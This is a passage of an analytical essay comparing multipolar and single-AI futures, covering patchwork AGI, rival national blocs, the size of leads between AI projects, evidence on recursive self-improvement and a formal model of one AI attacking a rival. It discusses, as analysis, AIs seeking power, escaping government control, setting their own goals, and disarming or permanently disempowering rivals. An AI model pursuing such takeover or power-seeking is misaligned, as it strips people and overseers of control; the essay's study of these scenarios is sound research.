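*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) starts from a similar division of labour but gives agents a larger role. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has this ability alone.

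One example is a financial report that none of the four agents involved could have produced alone. The first agent receives the request and divides up the work. It has a second agent search for market news and company filings, a third extract revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth run code that analyses the trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

The economic argument for the patchwork is that the best models are too expensive for most jobs. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. The agents also need common protocols, or technical standards for communicating, to find and hire each other. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later, if at all. If it becomes almost free, the network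 could grow faster than its safety measures.

Tomašev and colleagues also argued from the patchy abilities of individual models, noting that most had time horizons below three hours in software engineering. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. This part of the argument is weaker now, because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The more a single model can do, the less general intelligence depends on a patchwork of models, although the argument from cost still holds.

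The two main ways to keep order in the patchwork are an orchestrator, which is an agent that assigns the tasks, as in the financial example, and a market where agents buy skills from one another. With an orchestrator, the change could be sudden, because a better one might draw new abilities from existing agents. People might not notice for a while. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily, and for networks that routinely solve problems beyond any member's ability, across enough fields to count as general.

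People could have very different roles in such a network. Tomašev and colleagues expect them mainly to direct and check the agents' work. But they also describe a collective of agents that sets its own objectives and hires people for narrow jobs, such as physical work that software can't do. The two arrangements might look much alike to someone who saw only one task.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies these markets by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the ordinary economy. A laboratory might build a sealed market to see how agents behave before any real money is involved. The paper predicts a spontaneous and open economy by default, because closing it off would require many parties to act together.

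Some people think something like the patchwork already exists. RAND, an American research institute, published a paper in October 2026 whose author claims that a distributed superintelligence is already here. The author argues that millions of models, agents and applications together achieve things no single model can, and that governments can't track them. The author concludes that regulating a handful of leading laboratories won't be enough, since open-weight models and agents are already widespread.

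The claim depends heavily on what counts as superintelligence. No single person can build an airliner, but we don't usually describe the aircraft industry as a superintelligence. To be one in the usual sense, the network of AIs would have to far outperform people and their institutions across most fields, and its size alone doesn't show that it does. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. The practical point about regulation holds even if the network isn't a superintelligence.

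Having many agents doesn't guarantee much variety either. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* discusses Moltbook, a social network where over a million AI agents registered within days. The agents debated philosophy and drafted a constitution. But according to the essay, most of them were copies of the same Claude model running in the same software, so their apparent culture could have been one model's habits repeated many times. The essay therefore concludes that Moltbook was not a patchwork AGI.

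### Rival national blocs

Other writers expect states to remain the main powers. Each bloc would consist of a government and the companies, chips and AI systems it can command. There would be two blocs, led by the United States and China, or perhaps a few more.

The number may be small because frontier AI requires a rare combination of chips, computing power, money, talent and energy. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, an interview with a RAND director, argues that no emerging power has all of these, so emerging powers will fall further behind the two leaders. It also argues that the leaders will find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into dominance, since they still depend on others for resources and markets. If both claims are right, weaker states would have little chance of joining the leaders but could still use their resources and markets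 to bargain with them.

Relations between blocs would probably mix threats with cooperation. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) predicts that AGI will increase tension, but points out that neither government could manage some dangers alone, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a weapon. In November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That agreement is modest, but it shows that rivals can accept a common rule about a danger they both fear.

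Some writers hope that deterrence would preserve the balance. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each side would sabotage any attempt by the other to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, so neither would try. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats several objections, including that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither could expect to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

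The national scenario depends on governments keeping control of their AIs. If they do, most people remain citizens of a state, much as they are now, and only the states' relative strength changes. If governments lose control, the AIs might become powers themselves, and the blocs could become an AI oligopoly.

### The AI ecosystem

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), a translation of a 2018 Japanese paper that predates today's chatbots, describes four possible long-term outcomes. In the upper-bound scenario, engineered AI never learns to operate without human instructions. In the singleton scenario, one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines strictly as having an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents.

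The other two outcomes involve many agents. In the multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but something external, such as a treaty, prevents it. In the ecosystem scenario, AI reaches its limits before any agent can dominate, and many autonomous agents come to depend on each other, as people do on them. Nobody could shut the network down, just as nobody could now shut down the internet or the power grid, and its overall behaviour might be impossible to predict.

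One possible limit is the difficulty of prediction. To outmanoeuvre its rivals, an AI must foresee what they will do, and the number of possibilities often grows exponentially. If that number doubles with each further step the AI looks ahead, a thousand times as much computing power would let it look only about ten steps further, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A moderately larger AI would therefore gain very little.

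Distance also limits a large AI's advantage. A signal at the speed of light needs about 130 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth and return. An AI spread across the planet can't consult all its parts faster than that, while a rival in one building has almost no such delay. The large AI could place copies of itself near its rivals, but those copies would have to act before agreeing with one another. Takahashi concludes that an AI can't extend its advantage indefinitely by adding computers or copies.

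These limits make a singleton harder to form but don't rule it out. Takahashi allows that an AI might gain a temporary lead by luck and make it permanent before the others catch up. He also says the multipolar scenario could count as a kind of ecosystem of superintelligences. The only difference is that one of them might still gain a decisive advantage.

### Several powers or one system in many parts?

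The table compares these worlds with one dominated by a single AI. The last column applies the earlier standard that separate powers need different aims and the ability to resist each other.

| World | Units and rough number | What orders their relations | Where people stand | Several powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single dominant AI, for contrast | One AI, perhaps with many copies | That AI's goals | Dependent on its goals | No |
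| Millidge's oligopoly | A handful of AIs | Deals, threats and alliances | Open | Yes |
| Millidge's fully diluted world | Almost unlimited numbers of AIs | Markets or natural selection | Open, perhaps as owners under human law | Yes, if aims differ |
| Hanson's em economy | Billions of ems in perhaps a thousand clans or fewer | Market competition and clan loyalty | Retired, living on investments | Probably |
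| Drexler's services | Very many bounded services | Human goals and software design | In charge of strategy | Depends on who directs the services |
| The patchwork of Tomašev and colleagues | Many specialised agents | An orchestrator or a market | Supervisors or hired hands | Depends on who controls the network |
| Rival national blocs | Two or a few states with their AIs | Deterrence and negotiation | Citizens of states | Yes |
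| Takahashi's ecosystem | Many autonomous agents | Mutual dependence | Dependent on a network they can't switch off | Yes, if aims differ |

The patchwork is the hardest to classify. A useful test is what would happen if one part refused to cooperate. In the financial report example, if the agent that reads filings refused, the orchestrator would replace it, so that agent is a component, however intelligent it is. But if the agent belonged to a company that controlled the only access to the filings, the orchestrator would have to bargain with the company, and there would be two parties.

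In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues favour building AI systems from many agents, each with deliberately limited abilities, information and permissions. They warn that if coordinating these agents requires a highly capable orchestrator with unrestricted access to all the information and tools, it can dictate to the rest, and the system can again be dominated by a single AI. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow duties, having several of them check each other, and sending critical decisions to people.

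These precautions would make the system safer to run but wouldn't necessarily make it multipolar. One company could own all the orchestrators and rewrite their rules at any time. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents copied from the same base model would have fewer conflicting aims within the group, which would help them work together but is also a reason to count them as one population. A market among agents with different owners would much more plausibly contain several powers, provided that no owner can shut the others out.

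### What changes when there are several powers?

Being first would matter less in a world of several AI populations. In Millidge's account, developers have a strong reason to race if the first self-improving AI will become a singleton. Safety work takes time, which gives less careful rivals a chance to win. A careful developer's best plan is then to cut safety work only as much as it must to win, but that is very hard to judge when rivals hide their progress. If several AIs will coexist, a developer that finishes six months late may only lose some customers.

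But developers and governments act on what they believe, and they can't be sure which world they are in. If two governments both believe that the winner will take everything, they will race even if neither could dominate the other. RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026) discusses how such expectations could cause misunderstandings and make countries behave unpredictably. The paper behind the episode, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), argues that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many options open as possible.

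Millidge also points out that a developer may have reason to race even if it knows it will finish second. If it expects any singleton to be bad, it can finish sooner to shorten the period in which the leader could turn its lead into domination. People who want a multipolar world may therefore have a reason to hurry, and they might accept more risk of building an unsafe AI.

Ownership would also differ. In Millidge's view, wealth means little under a singleton, because the dominant AI can rearrange everything as it likes and property lasts only as long as the AI allows. He notes that many people who discuss economics after AGI assume, without saying so, a world of many independent agents that trade with one another under human law. People who buy shares in AI companies today to be rich after AGI make much the same assumption.

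This claim is too strong if "singleton" has Bostrom's broad meaning, since a democratic world government could protect property as states do now. Having several powers would not guarantee that people kept what they owned either. If five AIs dominated the world and all agreed to ignore the human shareholders of the companies that ran them, no other power could enforce the shareholders' rights. People's property would be secure only if at least one strong party had a reason to defend it.

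Relations between AIs matter as well as the design of each one. Two AIs could each serve their own government faithfully and still fight a war because the governments have conflicting aims. But an AI with bad aims might do limited harm if its neighbours could contain it, and developers might learn from its failure before they built the next. Tomašev and colleagues therefore compare making a patchwork safe to governing a society, though they still want safeguards for each agent.

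The number of powers also affects which methods can predict what happens. Millidge suggests game theory for small numbers, and economics and evolution for large ones. Game theory studies choices in which each party's best move depends on what particular others do. A standard economic model shows how this changes as numbers grow. Suppose n identical AI companies sell the same service, and each unit costs c to supply. The price starts at a and falls by one for every unit sold. If each company chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce, the price will be

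(a + nc) / (n + 1)

With a = 100 and c = 10, the price is 55 with one seller, 40 with two, about 18 with ten and 10.09 with a thousand. Two sellers could agree to act as one and raise the price from 40 to 55, so the price depends a great deal on how they get along. With a thousand independent sellers, the price is almost equal to the cost, and we can predict it without knowing anything about the individual sellers. Hanson expects em wages to fall close to the cost of running an em for a similar reason.

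Evolution matters when AI sellers can copy themselves. If AIs that spend nothing on helping people have slightly lower costs, they can afford more copies, and after many rounds of copying they may make up most of the population even if their developers built very few of them.

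## Why might one system or project pull ahead of all others?

The case for a single winner rests on three claims: that one project will be clearly ahead when AI becomes able to do AI research, that self-improvement will widen its lead, and that it will be able to use that lead to gain control over everyone else. Few people doubt that some project will be ahead, but they disagree about how far ahead it will be, whether the gap will grow, and what a large gap would allow the leader to do.

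### How long are the gaps between rivals?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
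| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but a gap of 36 months fits only the more advanced design that the Soviet Union tested in 1955.

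Six cases from one rivalry are a small sample, and espionage often helped the follower. Secrets lasted much longer in earlier times. China, for example, kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand years. Cryptography may be a closer parallel to AI, because it depends on ideas more than on factories. British intelligence had known two of the central methods of modern encryption since the early 1970s, several years before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978, and outsiders didn't know about this lead.

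Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company is three to nine months ahead of the others, which is at the lower end of this range.

Whether such a gap matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts a week, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts thirty years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and there may never be one that is far ahead. The outcome is harder to predict for takeoffs that last months or a few years.

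Imitation normally helps followers, but Bostrom warned that it might stop working if they fell too far behind. He compared them to racing cyclists, who get shelter from the rider in front only while they stay close. The leader's methods might come to depend on tools that its rivals don't have. An AI would also have no unhappy employees for a rival to bribe. In a 2022 student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu Jialin replies that rivals can make their own breakthroughs instead of copying the leader, and that they gain time to do so if the leader runs into diminishing returns.

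### Could a six-month lead be enough?

Bostrom's best-known example assumes a takeoff of one year and a lead of six months. It depends on what he calls the crossover, the point after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. In the example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of the reading group on Bostrom's book, places strong superintelligence beyond the point where one AI is as capable as all of human civilisation.

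If the leader starts in January, it reaches the crossover at the end of September and strong superintelligence at the end of December. The follower starts in July and doesn't reach the crossover until the end of the following March. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence three months before the follower's AI begins to drive its own progress. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though both projects were in takeoff at the same time.

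The lead in this example stays at six months, but it becomes dangerous because most of the growth happens in the last three months. The result therefore depends heavily on that three-month assumption. If the final stage took a year instead, the follower would reach the crossover six months before the leader finished.

The follower may also be closer behind than the example suggests. In her discussion of the chapter, Grace pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. If outsiders can improve the leader's AI that quickly, they are probably improving other AIs at a similar speed. By December, the follower also has an AI that has been improving beyond the human level for six months.

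### When does a lead widen?

Suppose two projects grow at the same exponential rate, and one is ahead by a time L. If capability doubles in every period T, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L / T)

A project with a six-month lead is ahead of its rival by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, if both double yearly, and by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, if both double monthly. Faster growth therefore increases the factor for a given lead, but the factor stays constant while growth is steady and rises only if growth accelerates.

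A more general model has capability A growing at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^E

where k is a constant and E measures how strongly past progress feeds into further progress. If E is 1, growth is exponential. If E is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the follower catches up in relative terms. For example, E = 0.5 makes capability grow with the square of time. When the leader has been going for one year and the follower for six months, the leader is four times as capable. Four years later, the leader is only (60 / 54)² ≈ 1.23 times as capable.

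If E is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Bostrom illustrates this acceleration with a simple equation in which an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort applied to it (optimization power) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). In his example, outside effort alone doubles the AI's capability every 18 months. Then the AI also begins to add effort, in proportion to its own capability. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months.

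The table applies each pattern to two projects six months apart.

| How capability grows | Leader's advantage early on | Leader's advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of time | 4 times, one year in | 1.23 times, five years in |
| Doubling every year | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| Doubling every month | 64 times | 64 times |
| Bostrom's accelerating curve | 1.26 times at the crossover | About 8 times, 17 months later |

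In the last row, the formula gives an infinite gap at 18 months. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, as Bostrom acknowledged, but the leader might already be far ahead when they did.

A lead can also matter without widening. A project that stayed 64 times as capable as its nearest rival might be able to dominate it, but one that stayed 1.41 times as capable probably couldn't.

### Would self-improvement speed up or slow down?

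The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI could take over all of AI research and still make slower and slower progress if each new idea were harder to find than the last.

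They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally good model. Better algorithms directly change how easy the next discovery is for any researcher, and they also give researchers more capable AI assistants. Adding the two effects gives E in the equation above. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.3% directly and by 0.5% through better AI assistants. E is then 0.8, so growth slows unless people add more researchers or computers. If the second figure were 0.9%, E would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate without those additions.

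*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold with a "reproduction number", like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. By this account, an explosion depends on whether each gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, not on reaching a particular level of intelligence.

In 2008, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could pull ahead of all others. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite its own design could improve so quickly that a single project would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy, which would make it very hard for one team to outgrow everyone else. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarises a view similar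 to Hanson's that people often attribute to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI would spread as the Industrial Revolution did, with many projects growing continuously and sharing technology through trade and theft. Kokotajlo thinks one project could gain a decisive lead even then.

The modern version of Yudkowsky's position focuses on software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson, argues that once AI can do all of AI research, software improvements alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster, without more chips. This could let one company pull ahead, because a software explosion could happen inside its existing data centres, whereas new chip factories take years to build and would give rivals time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same report for the finding that past software progress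 did not sustain itself without such help from AI, so the explosion depends on how much automated research adds.

Millidge thinks such a runaway is unlikely, though he stresses how uncertain this is. One reason is diminishing returns: models improve by roughly equal steps each time developers multiply training resources, and the field seems to have needed rapidly growing inputs to keep a steady pace. Another is that AI development is slower than Yudkowsky's early work assumed. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) per second, and training a successor often takes three to six months, whereas Yudkowsky assumed that an AI might double its abilities in seconds or hours because processors are so fast. A project with a six-month lead would then be only one or two generations ahead, however quickly its AI produced ideas.

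More chips and electricity also take months or years to obtain, and software can't always make up for them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which algorithms only help if there is enough computing power to use them. Capability in this model is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is stuck at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further improvement in A adds nothing. Real algorithms seem to have some of this character, since recent progress has helped large models much more than small ones. However, this may be because developers expected more computing power every year and had little reason to look for methods that work without it.

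Progress could also stall if AI speeds up only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by about half and then stays there. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to be most useful for work whose results are quick to check, such as making a model run faster on the same chips, and less useful for designing new architectures.

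Millidge's objections are stronger against an explosion that takes days than against one that takes a year or two, which could still be enough for Bostrom's example. Millidge also mentions two ways around slow training. Future AIs might learn continuously, as people do, and developers can rewrite the software around a model much faster than they can retrain it.

Money could also widen a lead. A company with better AI can earn more, buy more chips and train an even better model. This doesn't require AI to do any research. Cunningham and colleagues think these economic effects work more slowly than better algorithms, but the effects are clearly already happening within companies.

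### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Claims that "recursive self-improvement" has begun are hard to assess because people use the term very differently. According to METR's note *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to accelerate growth or for AI that improves itself without people. By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has already started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff moving from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots in 2023 to using agents that write and edit entire files.

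Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Past data suggest that a one-point rise requires about 15% better algorithms. Based on growth rates in earlier years, they assumed that a given percentage increase in research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage. Each extra point must then raise research productivity by at least 15% to produce the next one.

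Their estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero, and Anthropic staff more recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

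This rough estimate is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over that period. The fourfold figure comes from employees rating their own productivity and is probably too high, so the true gain may be even further below the threshold. But the gain could also have risen recently without this being visible in the average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

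The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of ten times. If that estimate is right and research effort still tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even 9% would be enough. If research effort has recently grown much faster than it used to, as seems likely, the threshold goes back up. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether the industry is below the threshold, and METR's note concludes that we cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

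Other measures show that AI companies use far more AI in research than they did a year ago:

- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.
- A chart from OpenAI, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, as Willison (2026) notes.
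- Anthropic compared its models' decisions about research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

The two OpenAI figures measure researchers' use of AI, which may grow much faster than their discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly collect the fruit within its reach, but each return to the same tree yields less.

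An experiment by METR gives some support to this comparison. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times and a budget of up to $10,000, and the models made only small contributions. The task was a hard test of new ideas because contestants had probably already found most of the easy improvements. But it involved only one small model, so the results are weak evidence about research on new kinds of AI.

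In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) whether growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because such an AI might still improve its successors slowly.

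### Could the leader turn its advantage into control?

Some writers think that even a modest lead would be decisive in war. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and over 3,000 tanks.

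The comparison shows what better technology can do on a battlefield, but the coalition was also much richer than Iraq and faced no nuclear weapons. The coalition didn't take control of Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

A small project would need an even larger productivity gain. In the comments on Grace's instalment, participants discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this was too strict, since the team could steal resources or concentrate on defeating armies. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought governments were more likely to seize such a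 company's assets than to let it steal theirs. A project that started with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredth of the gain.

Bostrom also expected governments to nationalise any project they thought was close to takeoff. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the American government decided what to do with the bomb. A state could pull ahead of all others by taking over the leading AI company.

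The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a useful test of whether the holder of a large advantage would use it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a first strike to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The US government instead offered the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled uranium and nuclear technology, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union's opponents could easily have outvoted it.

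Bostrom thought the enormous human, moral and political cost of a nuclear war was one reason not to seize control. He also listed several more general restraints:

- People and states rarely bet everything they have on a chance of gaining much more.
- They often follow moral rules, or settle for an outcome that is good enough.
- They can't predict what a takeover would lead to, and revolutions often disappoint the people who start them.
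- Conspirators can't trust each other. If 60 people out of 100 seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of those 60 might then exclude the other 25.

An AI might lack all these restraints. It might want unlimited resources, see the consequences of a takeover more clearly and have no internal factions. With a large enough technological lead, it might disarm every other country without killing anyone, which would avoid most of the harm. Bostrom therefore thought a superintelligent power would be more likely to use a decisive advantage than the United States was.

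This argument applies most clearly to an AI that acts for itself. If a government or company controls the AI, people still decide, and they may hesitate for the same reasons as before. Even an independent AI might have limited aims. Wu argues that an AI with many objectives wouldn't necessarily choose world domination, although more power would help with most of them.

Rivals would also have time to respond. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb didn't explode until 1945. Wu argues that rivals can use such delays to develop countermeasures, and that blocking a takeover usually takes less time than carrying one out. This would depend on the balance between attack and defence. A leader might also fail to disable a rival it didn't know existed.

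Rivals might even attack before the leader finishes building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could start a war between great powers. A state that expected to be at its rival's mercy within a year would have a strong reason to act sooner. Rivals are therefore more likely to disrupt the leader if they are convinced that a single project can win.

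Palladium's 2023 essay *God Hates Singletons* raises a different objection. It argues that even if recursive self-improvement might produce machines far more capable than people, none of them could rule as a stable, unified agent. In its view, minds and states are only ever partly unified, usually while they struggle against something outside themselves, and they fall back into internal conflict when the struggle ends, so an AI that had defeated every opponent would lose what held it together. The essay instead predicts a new ecosystem of competing machines.

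Human minds and states are limited evidence about whether an AI would stay unified, because a company can already make exact copies of a model but not of its employees. Even copies might turn on each other, but a singleton in Bostrom's sense doesn't need complete unity, since it could be a democracy. The objection that an AI might become divided is most convincing against the claim that it could hold the same goals forever. An AI might stay unified long enough to disarm every rival, then split into factions a century later. Those factions would be separate powers, but all of them would be descended from the winner.

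## How do lead time, attack and defence decide the outcome?

A lead is decisive only if the leader can use it before its rivals protect themselves. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this idea into a simple model of a contest between two AIs. The paper seems to have remained a draft. The Center for AI Safety, whose fellowship supported the work, lists it without a journal on the profile page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, but marks another of his papers there as published.

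### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Both AIs in the model can plan, understand what power would allow them to do, and seek power. The leader, which comes first, would pursue its goals more effectively if no rival could interfere, so it prepares an attack. The follower expects this and prepares a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers another AI with no defence in place.

The model uses four lengths of time:

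- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is free to pursue its goals and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and complete a defence.

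If we start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins, the attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The follower's defence is ready after the lag time plus the takeoff time plus the defence time. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack < lag + defence

For example, suppose the lag is 60 days, a defence takes 20 days and an attack takes 70. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the attack comes on day 80 and the defence would be ready on day 90. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, those dates become day 1,070 and day 1,080, so the leader still wins by ten days. If the attack took 90 days instead of 70, it would come ten days after the defence was ready.

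Under the inequality, a leader that is even one day ahead wins if attack and defence take equally long. The follower survives only if the leader's attack takes longer than the lag and the follower's defence combined.

### Does takeoff really make no difference?

Bostrom would object to this result, since in his example a six-month lead is decisive because most of the growth comes at the end of takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff doesn't change the lag, attack or defence time. But their reply depends on assuming that an attack succeeds exactly when no defence is ready. This implies that a finished defence would hold off a leader 64 times as capable as the follower, which is hard to believe.

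They accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if success depended on relative capability. One formula that they mention, from the economics of conflict, gives the leader's chance of winning as

C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power or capability that the leader and the follower bring to the conflict, and m measures how much an advantage counts. With m = 1, a six-month lead gives the leader a 59% chance of winning if capability doubles every year (a ratio of 1.41) and a 98% chance if it doubles every month (a ratio of 64). The lag is the same, so the whole difference comes from the speed of growth.

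Takeoff time also doesn't cancel out if the two AIs take off at different speeds. If the follower's developers add safety constraints that make its takeoff 30 days longer than the leader's, the effect is the same as adding 30 days to the lag.

Part of the disagreement with Bostrom is about what "takeoff" means. His takeoff ends at superintelligence, whereas takeoff in this model may end well before that. A slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense could leave the leader too weak to attack quickly, which in this model would be a long attack time.

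### From rough guesses to probabilities

Nobody knows how long any of these periods would be, but we can still use the model by guessing only their order from longest to shortest. The table shows the probabilities that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give, as an example, to the six possible orderings. They imagine someone who expects the lag to last months but an attack or defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

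| Order, from longest to shortest | Outcome | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Unipolar | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Unipolar | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

In the first four rows, either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, so the lag and defence together are longer too, and the outcome is always unipolar. The probabilities of these rows add up to 0.92, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is at least 0.92. In the last two rows the attack takes longest, but it may still take less time than the lag and defence together, which would also make the outcome unipolar. For example, a 30-day attack takes less time than a 20-day lag plus a 15-day defence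 (35 days), but more than a 10-day lag plus a 15-day defence (25 days).

The other method needs a probability distribution for each time. Suppose each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with these averages and standard deviations:

| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | About 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

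In the bottom row, lag plus defence minus attack averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three times are independent, its standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1) ≈ 4.4. The outcome is unipolar only if this quantity is above zero. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.003.

We can justify a probability as low as 0.003 only if we know the times very precisely. If we kept the same averages but tripled the standard deviations, the probability would rise to 0.18. The times might not be independent either, since a tool that helps an AI find weaknesses in a rival could also help the rival find and repair them.

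### When is an attack worth the risk?

So far the leader has attacked automatically. In a more realistic version of the model, it compares what it can expect from attacking with what it can expect from leaving its rival alone. If p is its chance of success, it attacks when

p × victory + (1 − p) × failure > no attack

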